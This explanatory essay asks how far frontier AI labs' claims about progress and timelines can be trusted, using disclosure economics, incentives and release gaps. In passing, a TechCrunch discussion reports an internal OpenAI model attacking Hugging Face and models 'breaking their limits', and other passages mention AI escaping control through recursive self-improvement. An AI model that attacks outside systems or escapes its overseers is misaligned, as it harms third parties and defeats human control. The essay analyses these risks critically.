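# Can frontier AI labs be trusted to describe their progress and plans candidly, and what do their claims say about timelines?

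## What do AI labs say about their progress, and what would candour require?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They publish test results, research goals and forecasts, which investors, governments and the public use to estimate how soon AI will reach a given level of ability. These estimates are called timelines, and the useful ones give probabilities by date. Outsiders can check little of what a lab says at the time, because its newest models and internal measurements are private. They therefore largely rely on the lab's candour, which means saying what it believes and not withholding anything that would change the listener's conclusion. Candour differs from accuracy, because a lab can sincerely make a forecast that turns out wrong, or get one right by luck without believing it.

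OpenAI gave two much-quoted dates in an October 2025 livestream, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (Altman, Pachocki and Zaremba, 2025). Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said the company was planning for AI "research interns" that could meaningfully speed up its researchers by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. He presented these as internal goals and said the dates might be quite wrong. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called both "plausible" and added that OpenAI had "set goals and missed them miserably before".

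Seven months earlier, on 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) had answered a White House request for advice on AI policy. It wrote in its letter that "powerful AI", roughly AI at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the web post announcing the letter, Anthropic was firmer: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The letter's wording gives the earliest possible date, while "expect" sounds like a central estimate. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* quoted the firmer wording as Anthropic's comment to the government. Semafor reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected such systems to reach consumers "as early as next year", a claim about release that appears in neither text. In the letter, though, Anthropic also stated without hedging that powerful AI "will be built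 during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

These statements should be judged differently because OpenAI stated a goal, which a company can miss without having misled anyone, while Anthropic gave a government a forecast, which will prove right or wrong.

### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but each lab defines it differently. In *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off*, Axios collected leaders' statements from early 2025 and complained that a date a few years out is close enough to tantalise but far enough off that most people will have forgotten the promise. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, thought AGI was "probably a handful of years away". Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally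 understood it", which does not specify a definition. On the October livestream, he called the term "hugely overloaded" and said it was more useful to state and define the March 2028 goal.

Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI". The letter lists four properties: intellect matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use of every interface available to a person working at a computer, independent work on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and control of laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which the letter cites, describes a more capable system, with millions of copies that run at 10 to 100 times human speed and are more skilled than the most capable people.

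A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, however long the model itself runs. The best-known figures come from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and cover mostly software tasks. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of AI's part in its own research as of mid-2026, the horizon for Claude models rises from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours two years later, and the doubling time shortens from seven months to about four. Labs use the idea loosely. Pachocki's "about five hours" for the models of October 2025 relied on their results in a programming olympiad, not on a sample of ordinary work.

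Research automation is the use of AI to build better AI, from writing code to choosing what to study. Fully automated research would be recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. Anthropic says "we are not there yet". Many safety researchers fear that such a loop could set off what Fortune (2026) describes as an "intelligence explosion", with AI systems advancing beyond people's ability to control them.

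Claims about research automation matter more for timelines than any others, because they affect estimates of how soon every other advance will arrive. Suppose some future level of AI is four steps away and each step takes researchers 12 months without AI's help, for a total of 48 months. Now suppose the models from each step speed up the next, so that the four steps proceed at 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 times the original pace. They then take 12, 8, 6 and 4 months, and the total falls to 30. These multipliers are invented, and the real ones are disputed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warns that the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottleneck, and that computing power also limits progress. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a sceptical analysis from an AI safety group in late 2025, accepts that automation could shorten timelines substantially,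 but argues that AI can speed up engineering quite a bit before the overall rate of progress changes much. Anthropic in effect replies that most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is the kind of work its models already do well.

### Four kinds of claim

Outsiders can check a claim about what exists now against records made at the time, if they get to see them. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, which a person with the logs could check. It also reported that by its own measurements it had reached the intern goal, but checking that would also require an agreed meaning of "intern". A true report can still suggest more progress than there was. Anthropic wrote that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, then added that this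 was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". OpenAI likewise cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep up with its usage figures. Candour requires such caveats, and both companies gave them, although Anthropic put an eightfold figure near the top of its account and the caveat much further down.

A company's stated goal is false only if the company does not hold it. Budgets, staffing plans or memos built around a different date would show that, but a missed deadline would not. Announcing a goal also implies that the company thinks it can reach it, so a candid company would say how likely it thinks success is. Calling the goal "plausible" helps, but the word could mean a 20% chance or a 60% one.

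Forecasts fail when the date passes without the event, provided somebody has defined the event. Redwood had to supply most of this for Anthropic. It took the forecast to mean a probability of about 50%, since "we expect" suggests more than half and "could" suggests less. Then it operationalised it, which is to say it restated the claim so that a dated observation could show it true or false. By its test the forecast has clearly failed if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously cannot do any of the following:

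- carry on AI research without human help, at least about as fast as people would
- do nearly all the remote work of a typical research company or lab, in most relevant fields
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

Redwood put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. This differed widely from Anthropic's estimate, but both organisations may have been candid.

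In May 2026, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, offered a better-formed forecast, with an event, a date and a probability. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he saw a chance of 60% or more that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. If no model has done so by then, his forecast won't have been refuted, because he left up to a 40% chance of that outcome. Only a series of forecasts can show whether events that someone gives a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time.

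Announcements of coming models are harder to check than they look, because the company controls the release. It can delay a working model for safety reasons or for lack of chips, and it can put a promised name on a weaker model. Some announcements are too vague to check, such as Altman's promise on the livestream of models "much better" than GPT-4.5 "very soon".

A goal can also be reported as a prediction. The Information described OpenAI's dates as a "very specific prediction", omitting both the word "goal" and Altman's warning about earlier misses.

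### Where labs make their claims

How carefully a lab words a claim depends a good deal on the channel, and interviews and livestreams usually get the least care. When a viewer asked how far OpenAI's unreleased models were ahead of its public ones, Pachocki answered that the company had not been "withholding something extremely crazy", which was reassuring but did not specify the size of the gap. But informal remarks also include admissions that a press office might have cut, and "missed them miserably" may be one of them.

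Blog posts go through more editing, and the company chooses which charts to show. OpenAI published its account of its research acceleration under the company's name, as Fortune noted, so no single researcher answers for it. System cards, the documents that labs publish about a model's abilities, tests and risks, tend to be more technical and to include less flattering results, though the lab still chooses the tests. Redwood reported, based on the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card, that Anthropic's employees thought the model sped them up by only 20–40%, at a time when AI was probably writing most of the code they committed.

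Policy staff write government submissions to persuade. In its letter, Anthropic used the prospect of powerful AI to argue for tighter chip export controls and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. The letter's wording on dates is softer than the web post's, which could reflect closer vetting but could equally be an accident of drafting.

AI labs write their securities filings with the most care, because US law lets investors sue over false statements and misleading omissions in them. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in 2026, and the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The risk of lawsuits also leads companies to disclose specific figures. The May 2026 prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI, reported quarterly revenue of $818 million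 for its AI unit, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026).

It also encourages a company to list every danger it can think of. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300, including the possibility that models which "increasingly perform our research" could undermine that research. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the labs, concluded from a close reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" for an audience of investors, while basing the core business plan on recursive self-improvement. Legal care guards against statements that a court could find false, but it has less effect on what a company chooses to emphasise.

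### Four ways to mislead

A statement can leave a false impression because the speaker lies, discloses selectively, uses vague wording, or is sincerely mistaken. Any of these could lead the public to believe that a hypothetical lab's newest system completes most of the week-long research projects that staff give it, when it completes one in five.

Suppose a lab's AI system attempted five week-long projects last month and finished one. A research director who knows this would be lying if they said, "It finishes most week-long projects." The director could instead say, "Last month it finished a week-long project with no help from anyone," which is true but leaves out the four failures. The director could also say, "Our system now handles week-long projects," where "handles" is vague enough to fit one success in five or five in five. A director who doesn't know the true rate might say, "It finishes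 most week-long projects," and believe it, because the lab uses another AI model to grade the work and the grader has been passing failures.

A director who gives a false success rate may be lying or honestly mistaken, and would use the same words either way. An outsider who later learns the true rate can tell that the statement was false, but not whether the director knew it. Honest error is a real possibility, since OpenAI and Anthropic both use AI models to judge how often their coding agents succeed, and those models can be wrong. Even if a lab's mistakes all favoured the lab, that would be only weak evidence of lying, because enthusiasts make such mistakes in good faith.

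Selective disclosure is easier to spot once fuller figures come out, but someone may have omitted a number to deceive, to protect a trade secret, or because it seemed unimportant. Anthropic's account of lengthening time horizons is a small example. It describes them as the length of tasks that models can "reliably" complete, whereas the METR trend that Redwood describes is based on tasks that models complete half the time. The difference is large. Redwood's extrapolation for the end of 2026 is 16 hours at a 50% success rate, but about 3 hours at 80%. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic used "reliably" as a simplification or by mistake.

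Internal messages or testimony sometimes settle such questions. Without them, the speaker's later behaviour is some evidence, because a person who made an honest mistake has less reason to avoid correcting it. Redwood asked in advance that those who predicted powerful AI by the middle of 2027 admit they were wrong and revise their views if it has not arrived by then.

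## What do labs gain by overstating or understating their progress?

A lab speaks to several audiences at once, and they reward different things. If a company gains from an exaggeration, outsiders can expect its errors to be in that direction, though the incentive doesn't prove that it exaggerated.

### What each audience rewards

The need to attract investors mostly encourages labs to overstate their progress. Labs must raise enormous sums before anyone knows whether the business will be profitable, and Barfield (2025) wrote in *Startups and academics clash* that forecasts of AGI "help justify" the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and energy. He cited Altman's remark that systems pointing to AGI were "coming into view" and Amodei's that it could arrive as early as 2026. Both statements suited a company raising money, but we can't infer from that incentive whether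 either man claimed more than he believed. Meta was also investing heavily in AI, yet Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, said at about the same time that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI.

Customers like strong claims too, but a company that buys a coding assistant soon finds out whether it works. Labs are more tempted to overstate when few people can try the product. Anthropic offered its Mythos Preview model only to selected customers and said the model had discovered "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities" in software. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman compared this to announcing that you have built a bomb and then selling bomb shelters for $100 million. Altman runs a direct competitor, so he had his own reason to criticize Anthropic.

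Optimism about progress helps labs hire, because people who expect AI to transform the world soon will want to work where that is happening. Warnings can also help, because a lab that calls powerful AI both near and dangerous is offering an important job to people who care about AI safety. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. But recruits see the company from the inside once they join, and those who feel misled can leave and say so.

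Regulation gives labs reasons both to understate and to overstate their progress. A lab that wants to delay new rules gains by describing its models as modest. Labs' own safety policies also give them a reason to understate, because they promise stronger safeguards for models above set levels of ability. A model that tests just below such a level is cheaper and quicker to release, and a lab can get that result by testing half-heartedly, without stating anything false. A lab that wants something from government has a reason to overstate. Anthropic argued for chip export controls and more electricity on the grounds that powerful AI was approaching. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that their models were dangerous enough to need regulation and independent testing before release. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026),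 a story by the Associated Press, thought the companies were trying to set the terms of their own oversight.

Whether a lab gains by disclosing progress depends largely on how rivals would respond. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a Stanford course, Smith distinguishes news that discourages competitors from news that encourages them. A firm gains by announcing progress that only it can use, because rivals may cut back, but it gains by keeping quiet when it learns that a whole market is growing, because rivals would expand. AI research often yields both kinds of news at once, since a breakthrough may discourage a weak competitor while showing a strong one that the approach works. One would therefore expect labs to publicise results and hide methods, and sometimes to hide that they are ahead. Pachocki's assurance that OpenAI had not been "withholding something extremely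 crazy" is consistent with OpenAI hiding a moderate lead or having no lead. Axios wrote in April 2026 that AI companies were becoming less transparent as their models grew more powerful, which fits this incentive but could also reflect worries about security.

Labs have a reason to reassure the general public. Resentment of AI was growing by spring 2026, and in early April attackers twice targeted Altman's home in San Francisco. He wrote afterwards that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", which suggests that calming people wasn't his only aim. Television advertising is more soothing. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment.

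### When talk costs nothing

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it at the time. The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), which showed that such talk can convey less as the speaker's interests move further from the listener's.

To illustrate their result, suppose a lab's true progress is a score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. Only the lab knows the score. An investor wants to estimate it correctly and invests based on that estimate. The lab wants the estimate to be too high by a fixed number of points, called the lab's bias, which the investor knows. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the investor's estimate and the estimate that side wants. The lab can say anything it likes about its score.

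Under these conditions, the investor can't rely on exact figures. If the investor believed them, a lab with a score of 50 and a bias of 10 would say 60. An investor who expected that would subtract 10, so the lab would say 70, and so on. Vague statements can still be credible, because switching to the next higher one may raise the investor's estimate by more than the lab wants. The lab in effect reports only the range its score lies in, and the investor takes the middle of that range as the estimate.

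A lab whose score falls exactly on the boundary between two ranges must have no preference between them, so the estimate it wants must be halfway between their midpoints. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* that a bias of 10 allows just one boundary, at 30. A lab below 30 says something like "early days", and the investor estimates its score at 15. A lab above 30 says "well advanced", and the investor estimates 65. At a score of 30, the lab wants an estimate of 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65. At 20 it wants 30, which is closer to 15, so it has no reason to claim to be well advanced.

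With a bias of 2, the same rule gives boundaries at 4, 16, 36 and 64, so the lab can send five distinct messages. The investor's typical (root mean square) error is about 29 points if the lab says nothing useful, 18 with a bias of 10 and 8 with a bias of 2. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives the general condition. On the 0 to 100 scale, *j* different messages are possible only if the bias is below 100/(2*j*(*j* − 1)). That limit is 25 for two messages, about 8.3 for three and 4.2 for four, so a lab with a bias of 25 or more cannot convey any information.

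Each range is wider than the one below it by four times the bias, so a lab that is doing badly can say so fairly precisely, while a lab that is doing well has to be vague. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9*, gives the example of a manager who says only that a project "is going well". Vague good news from a lab therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the lab has made little progress.

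The investor in this example isn't fooled on average, because they know the bias and allow for it. That changes when the decision is yes or no, such as whether to invest at all or pass a law. Suppose the investor should put money in only if the score is above 50. A lab with a bias of 10 wants the money, and so recommends investing, whenever its score is above 40. The investor knows about the bias but still follows the advice, because the average score above 40 is 70. They therefore invest 60% of the time, compared with 50% if they had full information.

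All this assumes that the lab wants investors to overestimate it by only a limited amount. If labs always wanted a higher estimate, whatever the truth, they would all send the message that impressed investors most, and investors would learn nothing from it. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, concludes that this rules out cheap talk about quality. A lab about to sell shares may be close to always wanting a higher estimate.

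Some information can get through even then. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who only wants to make a sale. The seller has no reason to lie about which good is better, and in Wolitzky's example, telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. By the same reasoning, a lab's claim that its models are better at coding than at laboratory science is more credible than its claim that they are excellent at both.

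Having audiences with opposed interests can also make a claim more believable. In a 1994 model by Gigler, which Smith describes, a firm wants investors to think demand for its product is high and its competitor to think demand is low. Neither would believe what the firm told them in private. But a public statement reaches both, so exaggerating to one audience hurts the firm with the other, which makes the statement partly believable. Similarly, a lab that publicly tells investors its models are extremely capable is also telling regulators. But Wolitzky points out that a speaker who would be honest with one listener in private may be unable to say anything credible in public, because a second listener gives the speaker too strong a reason to lie.

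### When a lab can prove its claims

The results are quite different if a lab can stay silent but can't lie, for instance because an auditor checks whatever it publishes. Grossman and Milgrom each analysed this case in 1981. Suppose every lab has taken the same audited test, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each wants to look as capable as possible. If only labs above 90 publish, listeners will assume that a silent lab scored 45 on average. Every lab between 45 and 90 then does better by publishing. That lowers the average for the silent labs to 22.5, so those above 22.5 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until every lab has published except perhaps the very worst, and listeners assume that a silent lab has the lowest possible score.

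Labs don't disclose everything, partly because publishing may take staff time or give competitors a hint. If these drawbacks are equivalent to losing 10 points, labs that score below 20 stay silent and listeners assume they score 10. A lab at exactly 20 gains nothing by publishing, because losing 10 points would leave it with the same 10 it would get by staying silent.

Unravelling also stops when listeners don't know whether the lab has any evidence. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold forecasts that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. His answer, as Smith presents it, is that a manager with bad news can pass for one who has no news. If listeners think there is an even chance that a lab never ran the test, labs that scored below about 41 keep quiet, and listeners estimate a silent lab's score at about 41, well above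 zero. If they think the chance is only 10%, the figure falls to about 24.

The likely reason for a lab's silence depends on what it hasn't disclosed. Everyone assumes that a lab knows how its own staff use AI, so if it says nothing about this, the reason is more likely to be cost or secrecy. But outsiders often can't tell whether a lab has run an unusual test on an internal model, which is one it has trained but not released. If there were an agreed list of tests that every lab must run, a lab could no longer excuse its silence by saying it hadn't run them, even before anyone required it to publish the scores.

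The theory also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as bad news. An investor may suspect that a silent lab has a weak model, while a regulator may suspect that it has a dangerous one.

Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that managers forecast bad news more often than models of this type can explain. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits over late disclosure. Either motive could also explain why Anthropic and OpenAI add caveats to their own productivity figures.

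Most statements by labs fall between these two cases. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places them at the ends of a continuum, from lying without penalty to being unable to lie, and one company's statements can fall at several points along it. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) imagines a share offering at which the firm's officers present an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast and an impressive demonstration of new technology. The auditors have checked the accounts, but nobody can yet check the forecast, and the officers chose what to demonstrate.

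### How much reputation helps

A lab that makes public statements every month has a reason not to exaggerate, because people who catch it will trust its later statements less. This deters exaggeration well when a claim can be checked soon, but poorly when the claim is a distant forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab gains 40 now by exaggerating and would lose 100 if caught. It wouldn't exaggerate if the truth were coming out tomorrow. If the truth comes out in three years, and the lab discounts future losses at 20% a year, the loss of 100 shrinks to 58. If there is also only an even chance that anyone will hold the lab to what it said, the expected loss is 29, which is less than the 40 it gains. Delay and weak accountability both affect real timeline forecasts. By the time a forecast falls due, the people who made it may have changed jobs, and the lab may have closed several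 funding rounds.

Caveats reduce the penalty further. Altman's reminder that OpenAI had missed goals before was candid, but it also made another miss less embarrassing. OpenAI risked more of its reputation on its September 2026 goal than on its March 2028 goal, because the earlier one fell due within a year, when most of the audience would still remember it.

Experts' concern for their reputation can make their advice less informative. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2002) models experts who want to appear well informed and whom others judge once the outcome is known. Such experts can credibly convey the direction of what they know, but not its strength. In this model, a lab leader who wants to look prescient could credibly say that AGI will come sooner than most people think, but not how much sooner.

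### Are warnings of danger marketing?

Lab leaders and staff often warn that their technology could be catastrophic, and many critics call this advertising. The dispute intensified in September 2026, when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

Serazio answered that a sincere warning can also be a sales pitch, because investors in the most valuable companies in history expect the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than technology that could end civilisation. Richard Seymour similarly argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who talk of extinction mean that their own work is supremely important and demands unprecedented investment. Marx added in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It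 Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of AI agents escaping control attract press coverage and impress potential investors.

Other critics think the labs stand to gain control as much as money. Kristian Kersting, a German AI researcher, told Barfield in 2025 that the companies are in effect saying AI is so dangerous that only they can operate it, which leaves everyone else dependent on them. Altman accused Anthropic of nearly the same thing over Mythos, though he granted that some of the safety concerns were real. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction distracts from harms that already exist, such as the use of AI in war.

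The usual reply is that warnings would be a strange way to sell anything. They invite regulation, and if a product later does serious harm, plaintiffs can quote them to show that the company knew of the risk. Opponents can also use them to campaign against the company. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Nolan reported, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Nor have the warnings convinced everyone that Anthropic is responsible. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

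But how much a lab risks by issuing a warning depends on who is in government. In September 2026 President Trump was dismissing talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX", so a lab could ask for regulation without much danger of getting strict rules. Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years. That longer record is better evidence of sincerity, since it would include a period when the US government was more inclined to act. Anthropic's founders also left OpenAI largely because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, and they had a safety team before they had a product. They can't have invented the concern for a share sale years later, though the sale may have given them a reason to talk about it more.

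Calling for a halt can also serve a company's interests, because a pause can help a newcomer catch up. Elon Musk signed the March 2023 open letter asking labs to stop developing more powerful systems, and launched xAI the same year.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), summarised a discussion among TechCrunch editors that goes some way toward distinguishing real concern from showing off. Kirsten Korosec suggested that each report of a model breaking its limits also shows off its abilities, intentionally or not, and that investors may value the company more highly as a result. Sean O'Kane objected that the recent incidents didn't look like careful publicity. An internal OpenAI model had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which suggested that OpenAI wasn't fully in control of its own systems. O'Kane's objection is a good one, because a marketing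 department would want to advertise a model's power without making the people running it look incompetent.

Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than words. As Anthony Ha observed in the same discussion, Coxon gave up his job. That is evidence of his sincerity, and slight evidence of what his colleagues say to each other, but not evidence that the executives who stayed are sincere. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models, which delays a lab's work, but its spokesperson then cited the pause to the Associated Press as a sign of responsible behaviour, so it also had some publicity value. A lab's actions would be far harder to explain as marketing if it paused for many months while competitors carried on, or supported a specific law that would burden it more than its rivals.

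Timing could also help distinguish the explanations. Warnings that are mainly marketing should cluster around fundraising and fade when they threaten sales, while sincere ones should follow new test results and incidents, even at awkward moments. September 2026 doesn't help much, because OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares just as a researcher resigned in protest and a run of incidents came to light. Most versions of the marketing explanation also assume that investors pay more for a lab after its leaders warn of catastrophe, which could be checked. Internal messages that gave the same odds of disaster as the public statements would show that whoever wrote them was sincere.

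The warnings could be sincere and still be inaccurate. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested to Barfield that people who are very optimistic about the power of current techniques are more likely to work at the companies pursuing them. In an early 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, over three-quarters of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, while the heads of the labs were saying it was close. Self-selection could explain much of that gap without anyone lying. It also makes agreement among people inside the labs weaker evidence about timelines than one would expect from how many of them agree, since many took the job because they were already optimistic.

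## What do labs know that outsiders cannot see?

People inside the labs may expect powerful AI sooner than outsiders do because optimists take those jobs, but they may also have seen evidence that outsiders have not. The weight their views deserve depends on what they have seen and how soon outsiders will see it too.

METR, which publishes the best-known time horizon figures, got an unusually close look at Anthropic in 2026. A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was accelerating research there, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed employee surveys, staffing data, figures for training compute (the computing power used to train models), and test results for released and unreleased models. But it didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

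### What stays private, and for how long

Labs usually publish a model's test results when they release or announce it, so the results of a successful model tend to stay private for one to four months. Labs may never publish results from abandoned models.

Training trends show how much a lab's models improve as it adds computing power, data and new methods. They are more useful to a forecaster than any single result, because they help show whether the next step will be as big as the last. They are also useful to competitors, so a lab may keep them private indefinitely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI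 developers". METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure about it too.

Planned computing power is easier for outsiders to see, because large data centres need land, electricity and permits, and labs often announce them years before the chips are running. But a lab rarely says how it will divide its computing power between training, research and serving customers, or when it will start a training run. It may not say afterwards how much computing power a model used.

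Labs often publish figures within weeks or months for how much AI speeds up their own staff, but their doubts about those figures can take longer to emerge. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, yet also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public sentence matched the company's best guess but left out how close the call was. METR's account didn't appear until November.

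The same delay affected a judgment about danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published that opinion on 5 November, 113 days later.

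In a September 2026 essay, Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

### How long models stay inside the lab

The release gap is the time between a model's training or first internal use and its public release. Labs seldom publish both dates, and the starting points they do give differ. Some give the end of pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Others give the first internal use, or only the day they presented the model's results.

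| Model | Earliest known date | Public release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Results announced 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
| xAI Grok 3 | Pretraining complete by early January 2025 | 17 February 2025 | About 6 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early version in internal use 24 February 2026 | Announced 7 April 2026, for selected customers only | 42 days to announcement; withheld from general release |
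| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Pretraining reportedly complete by 24 March 2026 | 23 April 2026 | About 30 days |

The gap for o3 is a minimum, because the model must have existed before OpenAI announced its results, although OpenAI eventually released a different version. The gaps for Grok 3 and GPT-5.5 may be longer than the time the labs had a finished product, because a model needs further training and testing after pretraining.

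Suppose that time horizons double every four months, roughly the recent pace for Claude models. A lab's best internal model would then have a time horizon about a fifth longer than that of its best public model if it were 30 days ahead, and nearly twice as long if it were 117 days ahead.

A long gap before a release doesn't always mean that a lab is hiding a lead. Meta previewed its Llama 4 Behemoth model in April 2025 while still training it, then postponed the release, reportedly because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Labs also sometimes choose to reveal what an unreleased model can do. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and said it wouldn't release anything that good at mathematics for several months.

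### The November 2026 pause

On 30 November 2026, in Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous uses of a model. The pause delayed some launches. Anthropic had also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The passage, as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, doesn't name the models or give an end date for the pause.

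Anthropic also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. This delay is separate from the release pause, which applies to models Anthropic had already built. Some press reports confused the two. Johnson gave six weeks as the length of the release delay, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described the training delay as a pause in release. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, kept them separate.

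Outsiders can normally infer from a new release that the lab had at least that level of capability a month or more earlier. During a pause in releases, that information goes out of date because researchers continue to use and improve models that the public can't try. Any models the lab still releases are likely to be its weaker ones, since it has the most reason to withhold the strongest.

This had already happened in April. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public. On Anthropic's own capabilities index, Opus 4.7 scored 1 point above the company's earlier trend, which was within the margin of error, while Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. Anyone who followed only the general releases would have concluded that nothing unusual was happening.

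Delays are also a poor guide to how fast research is moving. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) modelled the six-week pretraining delay for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research would continue, though he thought this figure was slightly too low. By contrast, he estimated that Anthropic's new 14-day wait before using a model to improve later ones would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress.

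Outsiders can't easily confirm that Anthropic's training delay was a real sacrifice. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining some models and was moving to the next stage of its normal cycle. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic was using the announcement as cover to race ahead. Anthropic's original schedule would help settle this, but it is private. Amodei did say the company was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to work such as alignment and security, which is some evidence of a sacrifice. But investors didn't punish the company. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the shares closed 15.9% higher that day, though rumours of a research breakthrough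 may have contributed.

### What caused the jump to Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and by its own measurements the new model was far better. Anthropic used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the result because Anthropic included internal tests.

An outside analysis of Anthropic's figures estimated that the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview represented more than eight months of progress in two months. Before Opus 4.6, scores had risen by 15.7 points a year. Anthropic calculated a rate of 67.4 points a year from then on, 4.28 times as fast, so two months at the new rate equal about 8.6 months at the old one. In the same analysis, the scores read off Anthropic's chart are about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview, a gain of 8 points that would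 have taken only about six months at the old rate.

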